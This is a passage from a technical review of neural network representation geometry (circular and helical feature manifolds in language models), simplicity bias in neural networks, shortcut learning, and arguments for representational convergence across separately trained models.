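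It is also unclear whether the weekdays form a continuous ring or only seven points. Engels and colleagues noticed that in Mistral 7B "very early on Monday" lies closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" does, as if positions between the days represented times. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested this idea in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), mainly using Llama-3.1-8B. They found the same shifts, but the largest was only 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. Moving the representation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.

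Uncertainty between two days doesn't fill the gaps either. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the representation moved along the line from one day to the centre instead of around the ring. In about 33,000 excerpts from web pages, the points looked widely scattered, but much of the scatter arose because the preceding text shifted all seven days together. Once Gupta and colleagues subtracted that shift, seven separate clusters remained.

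When they moved the representation in equal steps around the ring at an early layer, the model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly between days. Part of this pattern arises because the model's output has a separate word for each day, but a weaker form of it remained after they removed those words from the measurement. A concept with only seven values is also the most likely to look discrete, so the result may not carry over to concepts such as colours or quantities that take many values.

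### A curve for counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026, first published online in October 2025) offers a better candidate for a continuous curve. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, breaks lines in text of fixed width. In one prompt, the lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current one has 42. The next word, "aluminum", doesn't fit, so the correct output is a newline. This is hard for the model because it receives tokens as numbers that don't indicate how many characters each token contains.

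The researchers first searched for the relevant representations directly and made little progress. They succeeded after examining a learned dictionary, similar to that of a sparse autoencoder, in which ten features were active at different, overlapping ranges of the character count, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65. This suggested that each feature covered a piece of a single curve. They then averaged the model's representations for each count from 1 to 150. Six directions captured 95% of the variation among these averages, and within those directions the averages traced a twisting curve that resembles a helix when viewed in three dimensions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that such dictionaries can capture a manifold either piece by piece, as here, or with a compact group of vectors whose combinations contain the whole manifold.

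A weighted sum of the neurons' activities also predicted the count very well (*R*<sup>2</sup> = 0.985), although the activities for different counts don't lie on a straight line. So even when a linear formula accurately predicts a quantity from a layer's activities, we learn little about the shape of the layer's representation of that quantity.

Two interventions link the curve to the model's behaviour. Removing the directions that contain the curve made the model much worse at predicting newlines but had little effect on other tokens. Replacing the average representation for a count of 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

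Gurnee and colleagues also worked out much of the computation:

1. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens, build up the count from the lengths of the tokens. Each head in the first layer contributes roughly a straight line, and their sum is curved.
2. Other heads compare the count with the line width, which has its own curve. They rotate one curve against the other so that a count lines up with a width slightly larger than itself. The match is then strongest just before the end of the line.
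3. One such head responds almost identically to 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several heads that respond most strongly at different distances.
4. Near the output, the characters remaining and the length of the next word vary in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't.

Knowing the mechanism let them construct a kind of optical illusion for the model. Some of the counting heads also respond to "@@", which marks positions in files that record changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the prompt disrupted the newline prediction, but most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. They did not study how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, or how it handles uncertainty about the count. The method worked because they knew which quantity to look for,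 and few concepts are as easy to parametrise as a character count.

### Why these shapes arise

Modell and colleagues explain why distances along such a curve might reflect distances between the values of a feature. They treat a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, such as the dates of the year and the number of days separating them. If the representations are scaled to length 1, the squared distance between two of them is 2 − 2*s*, where *s* is their inner product. If also *s* ≈ 1 − *cd*<sup>2</sup> for nearby values, where *d* is the distance between the values and *c* is a constant, their representations are about √(2*c*) × *d* apart. Adding up many short steps shows that the length of the curve is proportional to the distance travelled through the feature's values, however much the curve bends.

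They reduced the representations to a few dimensions and found this proportionality for dates of the year in an OpenAI embedding model, with a correlation of 0.97. Colours fitted less well. The years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 did not fit at all until the researchers replaced the ordinary distance between years with a logarithmic one counted back from 2019, when OpenAI released the model. The correlation was then 0.99. They chose this scale after the ordinary one failed, so the fit is suggestive but not an independent test. The theorem also assumes that nearby values have similar representations and does not explain why a network would learn such representations.

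Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the similarity from text. Their theory concerns word embeddings, simple models that assign one vector to each word and learn only from how often words appear near each other. With enough dimensions, the inner product of two words' vectors approximates the logarithm of how much more often the words occur together than they would by chance. Huh and colleagues propose this quantity as the endpoint of convergence. For two months of the year, it depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the calendar, so it is about the same for April and June as for September and November.

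This symmetry produces circles. For example, suppose each of the four seasons scores 2 with itself, 1 with each of its two neighbours and 0 with the opposite season. Each row of the table averages 1, and subtracting that average leaves 1, 0 and −1. These are exactly the inner products between the points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which lie on a circle in seasonal order.

For twelve months, let *C*(*m*) be the score of two months that are *m* apart, with *C*(*m*) = *C*(−*m*). Give each month *j* the value cos(2π*j*/12), and for some month *i* add up the values of all the months, weighting each by its score with *i*. If we write *j* = *i* + *m*, the total is

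Σ *C*(*m*) cos(2π(*i* + *m*)/12) = cos(2π*i*/12) Σ *C*(*m*) cos(2π*m*/12) − sin(2π*i*/12) Σ *C*(*m*) sin(2π*m*/12).

The last sum is zero, because the terms for *m* and −*m* cancel. What remains is month *i*'s own value, cos(2π*i*/12), multiplied by a number *λ* = Σ *C*(*m*) cos(2π*m*/12) that is the same for every month. A pattern that the table merely rescales like this is an eigenvector. The sine pattern is another, with the same *λ*. Embedding models use the eigenvectors with the largest *λ* as coordinates, each multiplied by √*λ*, so month *i* has the coordinates

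√*λ* cos(2π*i*/12) and √*λ* sin(2π*i*/12),

up to a common scale. This is a point on a circle.

Waves that repeat two or more times a year are also eigenvectors. But when the score falls off smoothly with distance, as it does on Wikipedia, their *λ* is smaller, so they only add ripples to the circle. Subtracting the average removes the constant pattern. For a sequence that doesn't wrap round, such as historical years, Karkada and colleagues derive an open, rippled curve.

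They then deleted every month-to-month score from a table based on English Wikipedia. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months, excluding May, in the right order around a circle. Other words carry the same information, since "ski" appears more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". Adding a few strongly seasonal words to the month names was enough to recover the order, but adding number words was not.

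The proof covers only word embeddings. Large language models show the predicted shapes, but their representations also depend on context, which the theory leaves out. For example, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) found circular arrangements in another controlled setting, where networks compress lists of the words in internet texts. Arrangements based on correlations between words were more common when the networks were trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

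Word co-occurrence doesn't explain the character-count curve so directly, because the text contains no word for the current count. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the curve's shape to limited space. A straight line would make adjacent counts hard to distinguish, and 150 perpendicular directions would take up too many of the model's dimensions, so a curve that bends through a few dimensions is a compromise. In their simplified model, each count should resemble its neighbours and be unrelated to distant counts. Keeping only the five eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues from the matrix of these similarities produces the ripples. The mathematics is much the same as for months, but here the similarities come from what the task requires.

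### The same shapes in separate models

Several of these shapes recur in models from different developers. Months form circles in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, as well as in word embeddings. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B represents character counts along a helix-like curve. Removing the curve's three main directions sharply increased line-break errors at every width tested. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) finds that all the architectures it examined use the same class of manifolds for clock-like addition, disputing an earlier study that reported entirely different circuits in small networks trained on this task.

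Two loops can still have different kernels, as the encodings of the camera angle in the car photographs do. But Karkada and colleagues compared whole tables of inner products for the months and report excellent agreement among the theory, Wikipedia embeddings and a large language model.

Word co-occurrence in the text is enough to explain why the circle of months recurs across models. Two embedding models with enough dimensions and the same co-occurrence scores must have nearly the same inner products, whatever their random starting weights. Books about an invented planet would produce the same circle if their words occurred together equally often, so this part of the explanation doesn't depend on the text describing the real world.

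The scores may still get this symmetry from the real world. Karkada and colleagues attribute it to the seasons, which affect the words people write. In the case of month names, the text explanation therefore describes how representations could come to reflect the world, and it doesn't compete with the hypothesis of Huh and colleagues.

The two explanations differ where writing distorts what it describes. If Modell and colleagues are right about GPT-2, its representations place 1990 and 1999 much further apart than 1900 and 1909, although both pairs are nine years apart. This is probably because people write more, and in more detail, about the recent past. Models trained on the same text would tend to share this distortion, which would register as agreement in a similarity score.

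## Do neural networks prefer simple functions?

Much of the agreement between models in the last section came from the statistics of their training text. The combined argument also relies on the networks' simplicity bias, which is supposed to steer them to the same function. Standard networks do have a strong bias of this kind, some of it before any training. But it depends on how people build and train them, and there is little evidence that it gets stronger as networks get bigger.

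### Measuring simplicity

The usual definition of simplicity comes from computer science. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A one-line program can print a million zeros, so that string is simple. The shortest program that prints a record of a million coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the record, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Switching to another programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two. This constant is negligible for a string of a million bits but can matter for a string of a hundred.

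The definition also applies to functions. A function of seven yes-or-no inputs can be written as a string by listing its outputs for all 128 possible inputs in a fixed order.

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Suppose one could. Then we could write a second program that goes through all strings in order of length and prints the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. This program consists of the complexity calculator, a short loop and the number 1,000,000. If it is shorter than a million bits, it prints a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. If it isn't, we can raise the threshold until it exceeds the program's length, because writing down a threshold of *n* takes only about log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, and the same contradiction follows.

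Researchers therefore use stand-ins, most often Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from file compression. The algorithm reads a string from left to right and builds a dictionary of the pieces that have not appeared before. A repetitive string needs a small dictionary and gets a low score. The method misses some patterns. For example, it scores the digits of π as if they were random, even though a short program can print them. Valle Pérez and colleagues also tried the size of the smallest logical formula for a function and two measures of how easily its output changes. All of these measures gave broadly similar results, though they detected different regularities.

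### Drawing weights at random

Every setting of a network's weights produces a function, and many settings can produce the same one. The mapping from weights to functions is called the parameter-function map. If we draw the weights at random, the probability *P*(*f*) of getting a function *f* is the share of weight settings that produce it.

A single neuron shows how uneven these shares can be. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *w*<sub>0</sub> is above zero, and 0 otherwise. If we draw the three weights uniformly between −1 and 1, the neuron gives the same output for every input 54% of the time, compared with 12.5% if all 16 possible functions were equally likely. The function "both inputs are 1" appears in 2% of draws, and "exactly one input is 1" never appears, because a single neuron can't compute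 it.

Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 neurons, which can express almost all of the 2<sup>128</sup> (about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>) possible functions. In their largest experiment they drew the weights 10<sup>10</sup> times. The frequencies of the resulting functions closely followed a law in which the function at rank *r* has probability 1/(*r* ln 2<sup>128</sup>), so the most common function appears about once in 89 draws. Uniform draws from the functions would almost certainly never have repeated one. All the frequent functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The law implies that probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude, though most of that range is extrapolated because the rare functions are too improbable to sample.

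They explain the pattern with the bound introduced earlier, *P*(*f*) ≤ 2<sup>−*aK*(*f*) + *b*</sup>, where *K*(*f*) is a stand-in for the true complexity, such as Lempel-Ziv complexity. An efficient code gives the most probable functions the shortest code words, using about log<sub>2</sub>(1/*P*(*f*)) bits for *f*. A program that contains a description of the network and the code word for *f* can then print *f*. The true complexity of *f* is therefore at most log<sub>2</sub>(1/*P*(*f*)) plus a constant, which rearranges to *P*(*f*) ≤ 2<sup>−complexity + constant</sup>. When a stand-in replaces the true complexity, *a* accounts for the difference in units and *b* accounts for fixed lengths, such as that of the network's description. Both depend on the network and the complexity measure but not on *f*.

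The bound doesn't show that networks are biased, because a network that gave every function the same probability, 2<sup>−128</sup>, would also satisfy it. No string of 128 bits needs a description much longer than 128 bits. As *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) points out, the coding argument shows only that if a network is strongly biased, the bias will be towards simplicity. Unbiased networks do exist. Pointing (2024), in *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?*, proves that quantum neural networks have no bias under one common way of feeding in the data, provided they can express every function.

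The bound also sets no minimum probability, so a simple function can be rare. Parity, which is whether an odd number of inputs are "yes", takes one line to describe, but its answer flips if any single input changes. Random deep networks tend to give functions whose output stays the same under large changes to the input. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) infers that these functions are simple, but notes that not all simple functions are likely to appear. The bias seems to favour functions that are both simple and insensitive to small changes, which is narrower than a preference for short descriptions.

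A network might also appear to prefer simple functions only because it rarely changes its output, since a function that outputs 0 for nearly every input is simple. The pattern 010101… is just as easy to describe, but half its outputs are 1. Pointing found two types of quantum network that favour functions that give mostly one output but generalise badly on patterns like this one. Ordinary networks do favour patterned functions, so their bias isn't only a preference for near-constant outputs.

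### Weakening the bias on purpose

Networks favour simple functions and generalise well, but that doesn't show that the bias causes the generalisation. Testing this requires changing the bias and seeing whether generalisation changes too, which earlier studies had no good way to do. Mingard and colleagues changed the bias by changing the random starting weights in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), the published version of their study of seven-input functions.

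The experiments used ten-layer networks with tanh, an S-shaped nonlinearity, and drew the starting weights from a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. At *σ* = 1, the simplicity bias is about as strong as in networks with the more common ReLU nonlinearity. As *σ* rises to 8, the network moves into a "chaotic" regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and the bias weakens. Raising *σ* has almost no effect in ReLU networks.

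The analysis treats a trained network as a Bayesian learner:

*P*(*f* | *S*) = *P*(*S* | *f*) *P*(*f*) / *P*(*S*).

The prior *P*(*f*) is how often random weights produce *f*. The likelihood *P*(*S* | *f*) is 1 if *f* gets every example in the training set *S* right and 0 otherwise. *P*(*S*) is the total prior probability of the functions that fit. The network's design affects the result only through the prior, and the data affect it only through the likelihood. If *f* and *g* both fit, and random weights produce *f* a thousand times as often as *g*, training should also end at *f* a thousand times as often as at *g*.

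As the number of training examples grows, fewer wrong functions fit them all. A function that is wrong on a fraction *ε* of all inputs fits *m* random examples with probability of about (1 − *ε*)<sup>*m*</sup>. If it is wrong on 10% of inputs, it has about a 1 in 850 chance of fitting 64 examples.

The prior has to favor simple functions very strongly to make them a likely outcome, because the number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2<sup>*K*</sup>. If *P*(*f*) falls as 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any level of complexity. Mingard and colleagues found roughly this at *σ* = 1. If the prior fell only as 2<sup>−0.9*K*</sup>, functions with a complexity of 100 bits would together be about 1,000 times as likely as the very simplest ones. At *σ* = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10<sup>25</sup>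 times as likely as the average function, yet random networks mostly produced complex ones.

They then trained both kinds of network on half of the inputs and tested them on the rest. On simple targets, the networks with *σ* = 8 made many more errors than those with *σ* = 1 and typically learned functions more complex than the target. When the networks with *σ* = 1 made errors, they tended to learn functions simpler than the target. Both kinds did badly when the target was very complex, so the bias toward simple functions helps only because the targets people care about tend to be simple.

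Another experiment ruled out limited capacity as the explanation. The researchers discarded every learned function above a complexity ceiling and then raised the ceiling. A learner with no bias got steadily worse as more complex functions became available. The *σ* = 1 network hardly changed, although it could express the more complex functions too.

The starting weights also affect how well gradient descent works in a ten-layer network, so the difference in errors could have another cause. Mingard and colleagues provided better evidence by predicting the spread of complexities among trained networks. They multiplied the prior by an approximate likelihood, without training any networks, and the result was close to the actual spread at both values of *σ*. They could not repeat this calculation for photographs and handwritten digits because those networks are too big. For these images, they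 showed only that larger starting weights and more layers made random networks more complex and trained networks less accurate, as the theory would suggest.

### The order of learning

Networks also learn the simpler parts of a function first. They fit its low-frequency parts, which are the broad and gradual changes, before the rapid wiggles. Rahaman and colleagues studied this effect, called spectral bias, in 2019.

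A possible reason can be seen in a simplified model whose output is a weighted sum of fixed features, trained by gradient descent on squared error. The model's error is a sum of components along the eigenvectors of the kernel, and each component shrinks as *e*<sup>−*λt*</sup>, where *λ* is its eigenvalue and *t* is training time. In the circle of months, slow waves had larger eigenvalues than fast ones, and the same is true of smooth kernels in general. If a slow wave has *λ* = 1 and a fast one has *λ* = 0.01, then at *t* = 5 less than 1% of the slow wave's error remains, compared with 95% of the fast wave's.

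Networks also tend to learn simpler functions first under other definitions of simplicity. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, cites a 2019 finding by Nakkiran and colleagues that networks first learn a roughly linear function and retain it as they learn more complex behaviour. Transformers typically learn patterns involving one or two parts of the input (low-order interactions) before patterns that depend on many parts at once, according to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025).

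The order in which a network learns patterns can determine which function it ends up with. Once simple patterns account for the training labels, little error remains to drive further learning, so the network may never learn a more complex pattern that would also have fit them.

Researchers disagree about how much of the preference for simple functions comes from gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues argue that SGD finds each function about as often as one would by sampling weights at random and keeping only those that fit the data. Chiang and colleagues similarly found that random weights generalise well as long as they fit the training data. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) reproduced this result with a different loss function, but not with a network designed to have no preference between frequencies. They also started gradient descent from weights that encoded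 a complex function, and training did not lead to a complex solution if the architecture favoured simplicity. These results suggest that the architecture matters more than gradient descent.

But changing the optimiser can change the bias. In deep linear networks, an idealised form of gradient descent learns one main direction of variation at a time. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that a simplified version of Muon, a newer optimiser, removes this stepwise pattern. Sharpness-aware training, which favours weights that still work when changed slightly, also learns the directions more evenly. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) attributes better generalisation in transformers to this more even learning.

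The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different questions. Mingard and colleagues ask why networks with so many weights generalise at all, and the prior seems to explain most of that. They accept that optimisers add their own biases, and think these probably account for much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4.

### Simplicity as a design choice

Teney and colleagues reject the idea that neural networks are inherently biased towards simplicity. They drew random weights for many architectures and measured the complexity of the resulting functions by frequency, polynomial order and compressibility. The three measures agreed closely, and the measured complexity depended on the network's components.

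| Component | Effect on complexity |
|---|---|
| ReLU and similar nonlinearities | Lower |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales the activity in each layer | Lower |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | Lower |
| Number of neurons per layer | None |
| Tanh, sine and Gaussian nonlinearities | Higher |
| Larger weights | Higher, but not with ReLU |
| More layers | Higher, but not with ReLU |
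| Multiplying activities together, as attention does | Higher |

These differences carry over to trained networks. In one task, the network had to classify lists of whole numbers from 0 to 15 by whether their sum, divided by *M*, left a remainder of at most *M*/2. As the sum increases, the answer alternates faster for smaller values of *M*. ReLU networks could fit the training data perfectly when *M* was 10, 7 or 4, but they generalised only when it was 10. Some networks with other nonlinearities solved every version once the researchers scaled up the activity in each layer. Others failed at any scale, so a single measure of complexity doesn't fully describe which functions an architecture favours.

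Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLU, layer normalisation and residual connections became popular because people kept the designs that worked on real data, which mostly has simple patterns. This seems right, and it makes the simplicity bias less a general property of neural networks than the combined argument implies. Separately trained networks share the bias partly because their designers use the same components.

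### When the simplest cue is the wrong one

A bias towards simplicity helps when the correct function is the simplest one that fits the training data. If an easier cue also predicts the training labels, a network may learn that cue instead, which researchers call shortcut learning.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built images by placing a handwritten digit next to a photograph. One class paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck. Four well-known image networks trained on these images reached 100% accuracy by using only the digit. Shuffling the photographs between images had essentially no effect on their output, but shuffling the digits destroyed their performance. Yet one of these networks was able to learn from the photographs, reaching 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

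A second experiment is more worrying because the simple cue was also the less accurate one. Each example was a list of 50 numbers. A single threshold on one of them gave the right class 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 determined the class exactly, but the two classes alternated in seven bands along its range, so separating them took six thresholds. Networks learned the bands and scored 100% when the less accurate number was left out, but when it was included they ignored the bands and scored about 95% on new data.

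Those networks scored between 98% and 99.9% on the training data, more than they could have using the noisy number alone, so they had apparently memorised many of the exceptions. For a large training set, six cuts along one scale take much less space to describe than a threshold plus a list of exceptions, so it is hard to see this as a preference for low Kolmogorov complexity. The networks seem to have stuck with whatever was easiest to learn first. Shah and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. When a straight cut and a three-band pattern both predict the label perfectly, training builds up the weights on the straight cut and barely changes those on the bands.

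More training data can sometimes lead networks to learn a complex rule instead of a simple one. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes learning as an attempt to minimise the length of the rule plus the length of the corrections that the data still needs. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and is right 95% of the time, while the full rule takes 10,000 bits and is always right. Recording the shortcut's errors takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the full rule gives the shorter total once there are more than about 35,000 examples. On a partly artificial benchmark, networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features in the order that the best compressor would. But networks in the experiment by Shah and colleagues memorised exceptions, which suggests that they don't always behave this way.

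Different networks can also take the same shortcut. Shah and colleagues trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on the same artificial data, and essentially the same small change to the simplest input fooled all three. These networks agreed because they had all ignored the same useful information. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that we should be suspicious of a simple solution to a hard problem, since it probably relies on superficial features that won't work on other data.

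### Transformers and larger models

Transformers have a simplicity bias too, even before training. Teney and colleagues gave GPT-2 random weights, had it generate sequences of 100 tokens, and found that the sequences were relatively easy to compress. Replacing GPT-2's nonlinearity with ReLU made the sequences simpler, while using tanh or sine made them more complex. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) lists several studies that found similar preferences in trained transformers. One reports that transformers learn the shortest program that fits the data, when programs are written in a small language designed to describe transformer computations. Another found that large pretrained models tend to use shortcuts on simple reasoning tasks.

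Many of these studies define simplicity as low sensitivity, meaning that changing one token rarely changes the output. By this measure, parity is as complex as a function can be, and transformers have trouble learning it. Their bias toward low sensitivity can also prevent them from learning some functions when the inputs are noisy. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) argues that a model biased toward higher sensitivity might learn these functions. But sensitivity may not be the right measure for language models. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) finds that sensitivity doesn't fully explain why the outputs of GPT-2, Gemma and RoBERTa depend on only a few of their inputs, and proposes measuring resistance to random noise instead.

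Paren compared transformers with fully connected networks on a version of parity in which the network must also work out which half of the input bits count. The transformers handled noisy labels better but failed on longer versions that the fully connected networks learned when given enough data. Paren takes this as evidence that transformers have the stronger simplicity bias. But the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and were trained with a different learning rate and different regularisation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either architecture or size.

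Later experiments with random weights also don't support Huh and colleagues' claim that the bias gets stronger as models grow. Teney and colleagues found that adding neurons to each layer had no effect on complexity, and adding layers either had no effect or raised it. Mingard and colleagues found that their small networks closely matched calculations for infinitely wide ones, and they conclude that size is not an important factor in whether networks generalise at all.

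Model size might still affect simplicity bias during training. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* says that larger models seem to have an additional simplicity bias that helps prevent overfitting, but this is an interpretation, not a measurement. When Paren doubled the width of a transformer, gave it 30 times as much data and trained it for twice as many steps, it did worse on parity. Paren attributes this to slower optimisation on the larger dataset rather than to a stronger simplicity bias in the larger model.

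To settle the question, researchers could train one architecture at many sizes and record how often each size learns a simple rule rather than a complex one that fits the data equally well. The data and training procedure would have to stay the same across sizes. Developers usually give larger models more data, and this alone can reduce the variety of functions they learn, since fewer functions fit a larger training set. Large models could therefore become more alike in what they compute even if their bias towards simplicity did not change with size.

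## Why might different networks reach the same representation?

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect separately trained networks to learn the same representation. Few representations are good enough for many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to reach the best one, and simplicity bias narrows the choice further. Experiments on small networks support the first reason. The arguments for the other two have gaps, and the gap in the simplicity argument looks serious. Huh and colleagues also propose a specific representation as the endpoint, and they prove that some networks reach it in a simplified world.

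### More tasks leave fewer options

A representation that is good enough for ten tasks is also good enough for any five of them, so adding tasks can only shrink the set of adequate representations. Huh and colleagues call this the multitask scaling hypothesis. They treat each training example as constraining the representation in the same way, and they count next-word prediction as many tasks in one, which would strongly constrain the representations of language models.

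*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) similarly argues that if two networks keep the same information about a detailed question, such as a dog's breed, they also agree on any coarser question whose answer follows from it, such as whether the animal is a dog. The most detailed task is to reconstruct the whole input. On easier tasks, networks can differ in which irrelevant details they discard.

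Neither argument determines how a network will arrange the information it keeps. If a later layer can undo a stretch, the stretched representation works for every task that the original did. Adding tasks therefore can't by itself narrow the options to a single kernel, and we need experiments to find out what training does in practice.

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained transformers on questions about 5,075 real cities. The networks saw only an arbitrary code for each city, not its coordinates, and the answers to seven types of geometric question, such as how far apart two cities are or whether the line joining two cities crosses the line joining two others.

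Networks each trained on a single type of question arranged the cities very differently. Distance questions produced threads, angle questions produced a surface, and compass questions produced scattered clusters. Even networks trained on the same type varied with their random starting weights. Park then compared networks that had no type of question in common. Their average CKA, a similarity score from 0 to 1, rose when each network trained on two or three types instead of one, and levelled off at about 0.85 in most of the layers measured. In a network trained on all seven types, the cities formed a recognisable map of the world when plotted along their main directions of variation.

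This is good evidence that additional tasks bring representations together, since the single-task networks also answered their questions accurately. But Park used one architecture, and every question depended on the same two coordinates per city. Real-world tasks may have less in common. Huh and colleagues accept that a system that predicts protein structures might share little with one that keeps a car in its lane, and that shortcuts might serve such narrow purposes better than a general model of reality.

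### Larger networks might meet at the optimum

If one representation is best, small networks may be unable to compute it and may learn different substitutes, while larger networks can all learn it. Huh and colleagues call this the capacity hypothesis.

The argument assumes that different training objectives have similar optima. If they don't, extra capacity would let each network get closer to its own optimum, and the networks could become less similar. Even with a shared optimum, two large networks could compute the same function using different internal representations.

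Larger networks tend to get higher similarity scores, but *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that greater width or depth can raise the scores by itself. The trend is therefore weaker evidence for convergence than it seems.

### Simple functions with complicated internals

A bias towards simple functions does not determine a network's internal structure. The two skull networks of Kumar and colleagues show how much this matters, because people can inspect them completely.

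The skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A small network produces each picture by mapping each pixel's position to a colour. The picture therefore shows the network's response to every possible input, and one can plot each hidden neuron's activity as a picture in the same way. Kumar and colleagues started a network of the same design from new random weights and trained it with SGD until it produced an effectively identical skull.

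In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Separate neurons handle the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. The SGD network has no such symmetry until the output. Kumar and colleagues call its representation fractured, because it computes the two halves of the skull separately, and entangled, because features that should vary independently interfere with each other. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network might adjust the height of the mouth or make the skull wink, while changing any weight in the SGD network produced meaningless distortions.

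The SGD network's neurons might look disordered only because its natural axes don't line up with individual neurons. To check this, Kumar and colleagues plotted the activity along its main directions of variation and changed the weights in random directions. The contrast remained, and they found the same contrast in two other Picbreeder images.

Only a bias towards simple internal structure could favour one of these networks over the other, and ordinary training did not provide that bias here. Two networks trained with SGD might still agree with each other if their representations of the skull were fractured in similar ways.

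Kumar and colleagues' evidence from large models is only suggestive. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake, but they point out that it may have learned either one general procedure for addition or just more special cases. They also think that a network trained on a huge number of skulls might learn that all skulls are symmetric. If so, training on many tasks could produce structure that simplicity bias alone does not.

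Park's results on this are mixed. Training on several tasks gave networks a shared map, but the network trained on seven tasks did not always use that map across tasks. Park added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic by training this network further on a single type of question about them. When the questions were about angles, the network could then use the new cities for all the other types too, but when they were about distances, it could use them only for distances. Park suspects that either the representations are fractured or gradient descent fails to make the right changes.

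### Training for simpler internals

Gradient descent can find more orderly internal representations if the loss rewards them. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one network to draw an image and a second to compress and reconstruct the first network's hidden activity. They rewarded the first network for making its activity easy to reconstruct. A network trained this way drew almost the same Picbreeder butterfly as one trained with ordinary SGD, but its hidden neurons followed the butterfly's symmetry much more closely.

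They also tested the method on a transformer learning division modulo 97, a task where networks often memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones. The network needed about 12 times as many steps to reach 99% accuracy on new problems with weight decay alone as with weight decay plus the best version of the added reward. So gradient descent doesn't inevitably produce fractured representations, but weight decay may not be enough to prevent them. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that networks with less fractured representations also keep old skills better when they learn new ones.

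Braun and colleagues identify another pressure on internals, which is noise in the weights. Take the earlier network that multiplies its input by 6, and call its weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub>. If we add independent noise with variance *σ*<sup>2</sup> to each weight, the expected squared error for an input of 1 is

*σ*<sup>2</sup>(*w*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + *w*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>) + *σ*<sup>4</sup>.

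The bracket is the sum of the squared weights, so the error is again smallest when the two weights are equal. In two-layer linear networks, requiring the best resistance to weight noise determines the kernel completely, but requiring the best resistance to input noise does not, because resistance to input noise depends only on the overall function.

The simplicity step would be better supported if networks in general had to resist weight noise. But even in linear networks, the solution that best resists weight noise usually has a different kernel from the one with the smallest weights, so networks under these two pressures could still end up with different kernels. Nonlinear networks can also give the same answers with very different hidden activity. Braun and colleagues took a network trained on handwritten digits and rearranged its hidden activity for 1,024 images into a picture of two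 elephants, without changing its answer for any training image. Ordinary training doesn't produce such arrangements, though. Before they altered the network, training from small starting weights had given it a kernel that reflected the digit classes.

### Deriving an endpoint

Huh and colleagues' candidate for the endpoint comes from contrastive learning, which trains a network to distinguish observations that occur together from observations paired at random. They assume a world of separate events, each with exactly one image and one caption. Two events co-occur if they happen within a fixed time of each other.

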